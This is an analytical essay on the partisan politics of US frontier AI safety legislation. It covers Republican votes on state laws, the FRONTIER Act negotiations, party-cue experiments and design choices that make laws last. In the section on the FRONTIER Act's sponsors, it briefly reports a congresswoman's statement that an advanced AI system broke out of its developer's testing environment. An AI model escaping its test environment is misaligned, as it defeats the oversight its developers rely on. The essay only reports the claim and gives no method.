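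Idaho avoided a party fight over a 2019 bill by dropping its most contentious requirement. The bill covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial, and it originally required proof that the software was free from bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to correct, and a defence lawyers' group said the existing bail system was a worse injustice. The Republican sponsor then removed the requirement and focused instead on the public's inability to see how the software weighed its inputs. The Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed the revised bill, which opened the software's documents to public inspection. The sponsor also had help from the bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail.

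The frontier safety laws avoid most of these triggers. Catastrophic risk is a new problem that the parties have no history of fighting over, and the laws mostly require large developers to publish and report. But Jacobson and colleagues warn that support for mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may vote for a reporting duty as a first step towards stronger rules while Republicans vote for it to prevent them, in which case they will disagree over the next bill.

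That disagreement wouldn't necessarily endanger the first law. A Republican who accepted incident reporting to prevent licensing has little reason to repeal it while licensing is still on the agenda. The study can't show how often such bargains fail, because Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that became law, all of them passed before ChatGPT made AI a national issue.

### How Republicans voted on the frontier laws

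Illinois provides the best evidence of cross-party support for a frontier safety law. SB 315, which includes an audit requirement, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans voted for it, a majority of the Republicans in each chamber.

New York's RAISE Act also won Republican votes in June 2025, when it still banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The Senate passed it 58 to 1. The Assembly passed it with 119 votes in favor and just over 20 against. Democrats held 103 Assembly seats, so at least 16 Republicans voted for it.

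The California Assembly's 59 to 7 vote for SB 53 is weak evidence of bipartisan support, because 14 members didn't vote and Democrats, who held 60 of the 80 seats, could have supplied all 59 votes in favor.

In all three states, Democrats had enough seats to pass the bill on their own, so Republicans gave up nothing by voting yes. In Illinois, Senate Republicans had also already won changes to the text.

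Utah was a harder test because Republicans control its legislature. A House committee there approved Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Agreement among Republican legislators ended after the White House opposed the bill, and it failed.

Despite the quarrel, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote. His win shows that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI safety and still win a primary comfortably. It doesn't prove that Utah Republicans wanted his AI bill, because people choose candidates for many reasons.

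### The FRONTIER Act before and after the election

Members of Congress are more divided over AI than voters are. NOTUS, a political news site, sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills in the spring of 2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. The method was subjective, and a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after the site asked members to check their labels. A member can view AI positively and still support safety rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican and computer engineer who wants the United States to lead in AI, wrote such rules.

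Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It combined safety duties with a freeze on state laws, which would have given each side something it wanted. Both provisions would have lapsed after three years, so the two sides would have had to bargain again.

People who wanted stronger rules opposed the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They expected the technology industry to use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

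The sponsors then split the package so that different committees could consider its parts. Saxena reported that eleven bills on subjects such as research had cleared the House Science Committee by the end of July. The sponsors put the safety duties in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, and would stop states from placing new duties on developers in those areas.

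Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, she argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott Franklin of Florida stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Houchin was arguing for transparency and Franklin for a narrow scope, which also attracted Republican votes in Idaho and Illinois.

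Pressure for a vote came mainly from Democrats. In September, 107 of them asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a vote on a combined package in December.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which changed what each side could demand. Lau and colleagues also count six new Democratic governors, giving the party 30, its first majority of governorships since 2011. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

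On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the revised act would set a minimum standard instead of banning state duties, so more protective state laws would survive. The new version would also require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and in early December Trahan said they were still talking.

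The original agreement lasted about four months. Obernolte and Trahan may still agree on most of the duties, but Trahan no longer has to accept a limit on state laws to get a bill through a Republican House. This matters more for the state laws than any opinion poll, because it removes the most likely route to preemption for now. That route could reopen if Republicans win back the House, or if Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate and offer preemption to get them.

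### Which federal safety bills have Republican support?

The Senate had its own talks in September between Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican majority leader John Thune, and Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that sources considered the senators' bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. A researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic had alarmed members of Congress by warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

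The three senators had trouble agreeing on how far to go. Cruz described the aim narrowly, as legislation on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would give an official more discretion than requiring developers to publish a plan would. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Trump still opposed regulation, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked to the lack of consensus.

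Since the election, members of Congress have proposed stronger bills, and Hashim and colleagues compare the three main ones.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main powers and duties | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans, incident reports, independent audits | Blocks new state duties in these areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Trahan (D) | Adds audits of AI that helps build AI; sets no binding federal safety standards | Leaves them in place |
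| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Leaves them in place |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves them in place |

Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican backing any of the three current versions. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among state legislators, whose agreement weakened when a bill gave more power to the government. But it isn't a strict rule, because the strongest of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor and the mildest, the revised FRONTIER Act, doesn't.

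Other Republicans have sponsored intrusive rules. In 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Kyler 2026, *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*). These bills show that some Republicans support strong rules, but they don't establish that such support is common.

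Moran is also one of three leaders of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan House group that formed in November. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Membership carries no specific duties, but the group could still be useful after an incident, when lawmakers need information quickly and party leaders may not have settled on a position.

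Any federal law will need Republican votes. Even if all 56 Democratic senators supported a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans if every Democrat voted in favor.

### Real agreement or an unclaimed issue?

Some of the agreement between the parties is solid. The AI Policy Institute found that 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over none, even though Trump had by then revoked Biden's AI order and campaigned against state rules for more than a year. In the same survey, 61% of Republicans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing". Many Republicans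 either disagree with him about this or don't know what he thinks.

Republican officials had also shifted towards regulation when AI first became prominent. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In both years, Republicans expected much the same harms from AI as Democrats but were less willing to have the government act on them.

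This disagreement about government is the most likely source of a lasting party split. Politicians know how to argue about this old dispute, and each new proposal for licensing or government testers gives them another chance to do so. The three state laws impose milder duties, and members of both parties have accepted similar ones. Their agreement on incident reports and published safety plans probably reflects more than a lack of attention.

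Politicians can support these duties without wanting to keep them in state law. Fiefia is one of the most prominent Republican defenders of state AI rules. But at a December panel that Keith covered, he said states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety, while the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Neither party has made AI safety its issue, but both have members who want to. In essays on the 2028 election, Moran urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and Trahan urged Democrats to deliver guardrails before the election. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach. If Democrats succeed first, Republicans may begin to treat safety rules as a Democratic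 cause, even though many Republican voters now favour such rules. Neither chamber of Congress has yet held a floor vote on a frontier safety bill, so Republican members have not had to choose between those voters and the president.

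## Do people support the policy or the party behind it?

Many people change their view of a policy when they learn which party or leader supports it, especially if they know little about the policy. They can still respond to good arguments when their own leader disagrees. Research suggests that a party usually gains few votes from passing a popular law. So a determined leader could probably reduce support for a particular AI safety law, even among voters who want AI to be safe, and the law's sponsors can't count on voters' gratitude to save it.

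### Separating a rule from its sponsor

An ordinary poll can't distinguish support for a rule from loyalty to whoever proposed it. If 60% of Republicans favour a Republican's audit bill, they may like audits or trust Republicans. Researchers can separate the two by writing several versions of a bill and randomly assigning each person one to read.

Suppose that they show Republican voters one of four AI bills. The weak rule makes developers publish a safety plan, and the strong rule also makes them get government approval before they release a model. Each bill has either a Democratic or a Republican sponsor. The results, which are invented, look like this:

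| Support among Republican voters | Democratic sponsor | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak rule** | 50% | 70% |
| **Strong rule** | 40% | 60% |

Strengthening the rule lowers support by ten points, whichever party sponsors the bill. Replacing the Democratic sponsor with a Republican raises support by 20 points, whether the rule is weak or strong. These voters care twice as much about the sponsor as about the content, and they prefer a Republican bill with a strong rule to a Democratic bill with a weak one.

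The effect of the sponsor's party could also depend on how strong the rule is, which statisticians call an interaction. If only 25% supported the strong Democratic bill, the sponsor's party would change support by 35 points for the strong rule and 20 for the weak one. This would mean that Republicans accept strict rules from their own party but are especially suspicious of them from Democrats.

Researchers have to analyse Democratic voters separately. If Democrats reacted to the labels in exactly the opposite way than Republicans did, an average across all voters would show no sponsor effect, although almost everyone had reacted. Showing some people a bill with no sponsor also helps. If 65% of Republicans supported the weak rule without a label, a Republican sponsor would add only five points and a Democratic one would remove 15, so most of the effect would come from dislike of the other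 party. An unlabelled bill isn't perfectly neutral, though, because people may guess which party would write it.

### What happens when the label changes

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative college students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real programme, offering a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing. The other was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the same percentages with the parties swapped.

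On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. The size of the benefits had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Yet when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and the influence of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

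A later experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. Learning a party's position changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they saw in it. A Republican might see an audit rule as protection against foreign spies if Republicans propose it, but as pointless bureaucracy if Democrats do.

The students don't represent voters in general, because Cohen chose people with strong party loyalties. After he excluded seven, 72 remained, too few to rule out a modest effect of the plan's content. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so the students weren't reacting to party labels alone. But they had strong feelings about welfare, which should have made their opinions harder to change than most people's opinions about incident reporting.

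Cohen was surprised to find that both liberal and conservative students rated a plan more highly when supporting it seemed out of character for the party behind it. With Republican backing, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the harsh plan scored higher than the generous one, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance. If the pattern holds for AI, a Republican such as Celeste Maloy, who backs the draft SAFE AI Act, may argue for strict rules more persuasively than a Democrat would.

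Conservatives might follow Republican leaders simply because they agree with them. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope separated party from ideology by using Donald Trump, who had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy, so they could truthfully tell people that he held either kind of position. The people most likely to accept his view, whether it was conservative or liberal, were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump, and people who knew little about politics.

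So Trump could probably increase Republican support for AI safety rules as well as reduce it. His White House briefly considered making developers submit their models for government review. If he had backed such a rule, it might have won support from many of the voters who would oppose it at his urging.

### What Trump's endorsement is worth

Newsmax's *Poll: MAGA Willing to Pay More Taxes for Trump Policy* (2025) describes an October 2025 survey in which POLITICO and the polling firm Public First tried to measure how much political endorsements are worth to people. The 2,051 American adults surveyed compared pairs of imaginary bills. For each bill, they saw measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery costs, and who supported or opposed it. The pollsters left out each bill's subject and any arguments about it.

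Trump's backing for a bill was worth $65 a month to the typical Trump voter. That means these voters were as willing to choose a bill that he backed and that cost them $65 a month as an otherwise identical bill without his backing or the cost. An endorsement from Republican lawmakers without Trump was worth only $27. People who had voted for Kamala Harris would pay $61 for a bill that Democrats backed, and wanted a tax cut of at least $33 before they would accept one that Trump backed.

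$61 is not much less than $65, so the results are weak evidence of the unusual loyalty that Newsmax, a conservative outlet, sees in the Trump movement. The gap between Trump and other Republicans matters more for AI, because Republican members of Congress who sponsor a safety bill bring a less valuable endorsement than the president could give to its opponents. The amounts shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody had to pay. People also had unusually little other information, which probably made the endorsements look more important than they would be in a real debate.

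A second POLITICO experiment, in December 2025, randomly attributed actual policies either to Democrats or to Trump and Republicans. Support changed by 20 to 30 points depending on the label, according to Newsmax's *Poll: Party Label Drives Voters More Than Policy* (2025). Half of Republicans supported forgiving student loans when the plan was attributed to Trump, nearly as high a share as among Democrats. Republicans and Democrats both supported a 10% income tax cut when it was attributed to Democrats, but Democratic support fell sharply when it was attributed to Republicans.

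Newsmax concludes that Democrats react more to party labels than Republicans do. Its example of a subsidy for home buyers doesn't fit that conclusion well, because Republican support fell sharply when Democrats got the credit. The results suggest that a leader can persuade followers to back a policy their party usually opposes without losing many of the people who already support it. If Trump endorsed mandatory tests for AI models, most Democrats who already wanted them might well stay in favour.

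### Do arguments still work?

Party labels can change people's opinions without stopping them from responding to arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging*, tested whether a message persuades people less when they also learn that their own leader, either Trump or Joe Biden, takes the opposite side. The study used 24 current policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence.

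In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's 2023 study, learning a party leader's position changed people's attitudes, but they didn't ignore or discount arguments against that position, as David Rand explained in a statement from MIT Sloan (2023). Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the results held under several further checks.

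Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good argument for third-party audits raises Republican support by six points, and that news of Trump's opposition lowers it by ten. The experiment suggests that the effects add up, so support would fall by four points among Republicans who heard both, rather than the ten we would expect if party loyalty stopped them from listening to the argument. The argument would therefore be worth making even though it wouldn't fully offset Trump's opposition.

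Advocates may find it harder to persuade people in a real dispute than in the experiment. Participants saw the leader's position without the justifications that friendly news channels would repeat for weeks. They were also randomly assigned to read the advocates' argument, whereas supporters of an AI law would have to find a way to reach voters who had heard Trump's view.

### When party cues are strongest

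Cohen expected a party's position to matter most when a policy is open to interpretation and the party seems relevant to it. Most people already know what they think about abortion, so a new endorsement would have little effect. A party's opinion of kitchenware would sway few people, because kitchenware has nothing to do with politics.

Voters can interpret the frontier AI laws in different ways. Someone who hears that a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" could imagine a serious safeguard or mere paperwork. Most people have no experience with such rules that would help them check their party's description. They are also used to hearing politicians argue about regulation, so they are likely to think a party's view is relevant.

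Voters face a similar problem with trade agreements, which hardly anybody reads. Ma and Miles (2025) point out in *Uncertain Signals* that about 39% of Americans in 2017 thought the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had been bad for the country. In 2020, 80% expected its replacement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, to be good for the country, although the two agreements are very similar. Different pollsters asked those questions at different times, so party cues can't explain the whole gap, but people don't judge an agreement only by its contents.

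Ma and Miles ran two experiments in which they varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. People who learned this were also more likely to look for further information. Good news, such as support from their own party, made little difference.

If opinions on AI rules work the same way, a safety law would gain little from a friendly endorsement but could lose a lot from a hostile one. That is far from certain, because equivalent cues had no significant effect on people's views of tax and youth employment policies. Ma and Miles think trade is special because it makes people anxious about who will lose economically. AI causes similar anxiety, but an incident reporting rule doesn't determine which jobs are automated.

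*Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, which found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. Someone who wants to protect an AI law from a party fight would therefore do better to explain plainly what developers must do than to ask voters to keep an open mind.

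People can also take cues from votes in Congress. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* cites an experiment in which people who learned how each party had voted on a bill moved their opinions towards their party's position. Congress has not held a floor vote on a frontier safety bill, so voters have had no national cue of this kind. The state votes gave them a mild cue, since no House member in Illinois voted against SB 315 and both parties could claim credit for it.

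People may also have firm opinions about a goal but weak ones about how to reach it. According to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten American adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said in October 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A politician who dislikes SB 53 can agree that AI must stay under control but say that this law is the wrong way to do it. NAFTA's critics made the same kind of argument when they attacked it as a bad deal and promised a better one, at a time when most Americans thought well of trade in general.

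### Have party cues already affected opinion on AI?

The most direct test would randomly vary the sponsor of an AI safety rule. Some research on AI opinion comes close but doesn't vary the sponsor. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a planned experiment with 600 to 800 people, some of whom would first reflect on an economic or cultural group they belong to. Participants would then give their views on AI policies and divide $100 among four organisations. The experiment could show whether group identity affects opinions on AI, but not whether those opinions change when a particular party supports a law.

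Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about how companies should adjust the output of their AI systems. People in both countries strongly supported making the systems accurate and safe. They were more cautious about adjusting answers to reduce bias or to portray the world as it should be. Political ideology made more difference to opinions on these idealised portrayals in the United States than in Germany.

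That pattern fits the idea that safety is less partisan than fairness, as do the fights over state AI bills. But the survey compared people who already differed in many ways, so it can't show that a party changed anyone's mind. Its questions were also about chatbots' answers rather than laws. Someone who wants a chatbot to refuse to give bomb-making instructions may still dislike a state audit of the company that built it.

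Comparing answers with and without a named sponsor can easily mislead, as a poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, shows. The group first asked about a bill to stop states from regulating AI, without naming a sponsor, and 57% of Democrats opposed it. It then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the bill's main backers, and 71% said that Democratic leaders should oppose it. Some of the 14-point difference may come from Trump's name. But the first question asked what people thought and the second asked what their leaders should do, and the same people answered one after the other.

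Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI have moved apart over the past year. In May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the previous year, compared with 35% of Democrats (Axios, 2026). Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured his supporters. It also notes that young people lean left and worry about entry-level jobs, so age could explain part of the difference.

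Voters may now take cues from AI companies as well as from parties. California Political Review's *The tech industry has officially become Republican-coded* (2026) reports a POLITICO poll which found that voters across the political spectrum assume most leading technology executives are conservative. More people named the technology industry than any other as the Republican Party's biggest financial backer. Voters who believe this may guess the parties' positions on a safety law from the industry's reaction, even if no politician has commented on it. Guessing this way could mislead them about Illinois's law, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported and several trade groups fought.

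### Trump's June order as a natural test

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to voluntarily submit their models for a federal review of security risks. If Republicans take their views on AI rules from him, their answers to pollsters should have changed afterwards. Several organisations polled people about AI regulation within a few weeks of the order.

| When | What the poll asked | Republicans in favour |
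|---|---|---|
| May | Independent audits of advanced AI companies | 85% |
| 15–18 May | Putting the public interest ahead of innovation | 77% |
| 10–11 June | A formal government review before the most advanced models go on wide release | 64% |
| Published 20 July | A government test for new AI programs that make critical decisions about people | 69–91%, depending on the state or district |

The audit figure comes from a poll of 750 Republican voters by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Fox News (2026) asked about the public interest and innovation. The June result is from the AI Policy Institute, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (2026). The July range comes from the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts.

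The polls asked about different things, so the fall from 85% to 64% isn't clear evidence of the order's effect. An audit by an outside firm demands less than a government review that a model must go through before release. ARI also described the audits as a way to verify that systems were secure and posed no major national security risk, a goal few Republicans would want to oppose. Another ARI question offered a choice of a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or neither. Only 9% chose neither, but the question offered no lighter form of regulation. The tests in the July poll were for software that makes decisions about things like loans and hiring, not for frontier models.

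Even if the questions had been identical, it wouldn't be clear how Trump's order should have changed Republicans' answers. The order invited companies to have their models reviewed but didn't require it, which suggested to Republicans that government testing was worthwhile but shouldn't be mandatory. A loyal Republican could have become more favourable to testing and less favourable to compulsion, and a question about mandatory tests would have mixed the two reactions. The June poll also took place just over a week after Trump signed the order, and many people may not have heard of it.

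The polls rule out a collapse in support. Only about a third of the June sample were Republicans, so the 64% could be off by around seven points, but even then a majority would favour a formal review that went further than the president's order. If most of these voters didn't know his position, though, the polls don't show whether they would still support such a review after learning it.

The same doubt applies to opinion on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, found that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who wanted Congress to override these laws. Trump had already signed an order asking for a national framework that would override them. The result is encouraging for the state laws, but respondents who opposed an override may have been thinking of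 their own state's powers, and might answer differently if Trump asked them to choose between those powers and his plan.

With little extra work, a pollster could ask one group of Republicans whether the government should require tests before release, and ask another group the same question after telling them that Trump prefers voluntary tests. Any difference larger than chance would measure his influence on Republican support for that rule at that moment. Boston 25 News reported that by October, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so his opposition might also strengthen support for a rule among non-Republicans.

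### Do popular laws win votes?

Galvin and Thurston argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that voters seldom reward the party that gives them a good law, though politicians often assume they will. If voters did, a safety law would be well protected, because its sponsors would campaign on it and its opponents would fear losing votes if they repealed it.

For a law to win a party lasting support, voters must credit the party with something they like about the law, become more attached to the party, and then vote for it reliably. Suppose that 30% of voters know which party passed an AI law and like what the law does, that one in five of these become attached to the party, and that half of those vote for it regularly. These numbers are invented and probably generous. Even so, the party would get only 3% of voters this way, and some of them would have voted for it anyway.

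The benefits of President Obama's 2009 economic stimulus were hard to see. In its first year, it paid for improvements to 22,000 miles of road but only 230 miles of new road. Much of the rest of the money prevented cuts in state services or went to tax cuts that few people noticed. A year after the $787 billion package passed, almost two-thirds of Americans in a Pew survey didn't believe it had created jobs. Even among Democrats, only 51% thought it had.

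Voters do sometimes reward a politician for a policy. Galvin and Thurston acknowledge that in 2012, voters in Ohio and Michigan said they felt they "owed" Obama for rescuing the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler. Obama won both states that year. But the rescue was unusually easy to see and to connect with him, and Trump won them four years later.

Party loyalties also usually form when people are young, and it takes an extraordinary event to change them. Galvin and Thurston argue that party loyalty shapes people's views of policy more often than the reverse, as it did for Cohen's students. Someone who already dislikes the Democrats may refuse to believe that a Democratic law has helped, or may like the law without liking the party. For example, Republicans who gained insurance under the Affordable Care Act became more favourable to the law but not necessarily to the Democratic Party.

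The laws that people defend most strongly may bring the least advantage to the party that created them. In a 2010 poll, 95% of AARP members thought it important for a candidate to promise to protect Social Security. Older people defended the programme whichever party they supported, so Democrats gained few votes from having created it. Galvin and Thurston infer a trade-off in which the laws with the broadest support tend to have supporters in both parties, while a law closely associated with one party is more vulnerable when the other takes power.

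Obama's presidency is their main warning. He concentrated on passing laws much more than on organising his party, which lost more than 60 House seats, 11 Senate seats, ten governorships and almost 1,000 state legislative seats while he was in office. Trump then set about undoing Obama's policies. The losses show that passing many laws can't replace having a party strong enough to protect them. They don't prove that the policies won no votes, since presidents' parties often lose ground and Democrats might have lost even more without the policies.

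Even so, opponents may act on the belief that popular laws help the party that passes them. In 1993 the Republican strategist William Kristol warned that passing Bill Clinton's health plan would revive the Democrats' reputation as "the generous protector of middle-class interests". He wanted Republicans to stop the plan partly because he thought it would be popular. Republicans could resist an AI bill for the same reason if they came to think that passing it would help Democrats in 2028, whatever they thought of its audit requirements.

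### What sponsors of AI laws can expect

A frontier safety law is even less likely to win votes than the stimulus was, because voters can't see a disaster that it prevents. They would have to learn that their state requires safety plans, believe that the plans work and remember who voted for the law. By October 2026, three states had passed such laws under Democratic governors, but Boston 25 News reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

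Sponsors may benefit more from taking a position than from the law's results. The Institute for Family Studies found that Trump voters in Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI, and a candidate can promise that before any law takes effect. But the promise helps the individual politician, and the benefit may not outlast the campaign. That politician won't necessarily gain from defending the law's reporting deadlines in the next election.

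Policies may attract blame more easily than credit. Americans in states that had refused to expand Medicaid became less favourable to the Affordable Care Act. Galvin and Thurston suggest that they may have been blaming the politicians who passed the law for a decision made by their own state governments. Something similar could happen after an AI disaster. If a governor had cut the budget of the office that handles incident reports, or legislators had removed the audits, many voters would remember only that the state had an AI safety law and that it hadn't kept them safe.

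Voters who don't think of SB 53 as a Democratic achievement have no partisan reason to want it repealed, and Republican leaders would win little support by repealing it. But Democratic leaders also have little to gain from defending it, so its protection would have to come from groups that most voters never notice. The tax deduction for charitable gifts has lasted since 1917, and Galvin and Thurston attribute much of its endurance to charities that protect it with little public attention.

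Sponsors therefore have good reason to share the credit. Voters probably weren't going to reward a Democrat for being the lead sponsor of an AI bill, and giving that role to a Republican makes it harder for the next Republican leader to tell supporters that it is the Democrats' law.

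## Which design choices make a safety law last, and at what cost?

A safety law is most likely to last if it is a permanent statute with its own staff and money, because opponents then have to pass a new law to get rid of it. The riskiest choice is a sunset clause. Two American security laws with sunset clauses have expired in recent years even though both parties, the affected industries and the administration at the time wanted to keep them. But making a law hard to repeal also makes its mistakes harder to fix, and AI changes fast enough for those mistakes to matter. The frontier AI laws passed so far are also mild, so a drafter who thinks only of survival may preserve weak protections.

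### What a drafter can choose

| Choice | Easier to end | Harder to end | Price of the harder option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order, which a new president can revoke alone | Statute, which takes a new act to repeal | Sponsors need a majority too, and usually give something up to get it |
| Administration | Temporary programme | Permanent agency | The agency may outlive its power to enforce anything |
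| Money | Annual appropriations | Fees on developers | The agency depends on the companies it oversees |
| Level of government | One federal law | Matching state laws | Every state copies the template's flaws |
| Federal law's effect on states | Ceiling | Floor | Companies gain less from the bargain, so fewer support it |
| Duration | Sunset clause | Permanent duties | Outdated rules stay until someone changes them |

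Executive orders are quick to issue, but President Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. Creating a new institution is a middle course between an executive order and binding rules. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early and should have put more effort into building AI safety institutes. A new institute meets little resistance because it imposes nothing on anyone, and it can earn the credibility to recommend rules later. The American institute partly supports this argument, since it outlived Biden's order, though under a new name and with new priorities.

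### How a chemical security law expired after a 409 to 1 vote

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) resembled a frontier AI law in outline. From 2007, owners of high-risk chemical sites had to write a security plan, follow it and let federal inspectors check it. They also had to get staff with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme covered about 3,200 sites, or 7% of those that handled hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

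Congress had to renew the programme every few years, and had always done so. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for another two years. The bill only changed "2023" to "2025" in the existing law (Congressional Record, 2023).

Just before the Senate's summer recess, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. ICIS's *Senator’s opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023) reported that Paul would let the renewal through only with an amendment requiring every new bill to be scored on how much it duplicated existing programmes. The Senate could have overruled Paul, but that would have taken days of debate and votes. It left for recess without renewing the law, which then expired.

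Paul also objected to the programme itself, arguing that companies already had their own reasons to protect dangerous chemicals and that the cost of compliance kept new firms out of the industry. The complaint about duplication had some basis. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) cites an earlier GAO review of eight other federal chemical security programmes, six of which overlapped with CFATS for some sites. The review also found gaps, because the law exempted certain sites.

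Few people expected the lapse to last. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) predicted a renewal in September, given the overwhelming support for it.

In September, the Chamber of Commerce (2023) was still urging senators to pass the bill. In January 2024, ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) reported that Paul was still the main obstacle. Congress has not revived the programme since.

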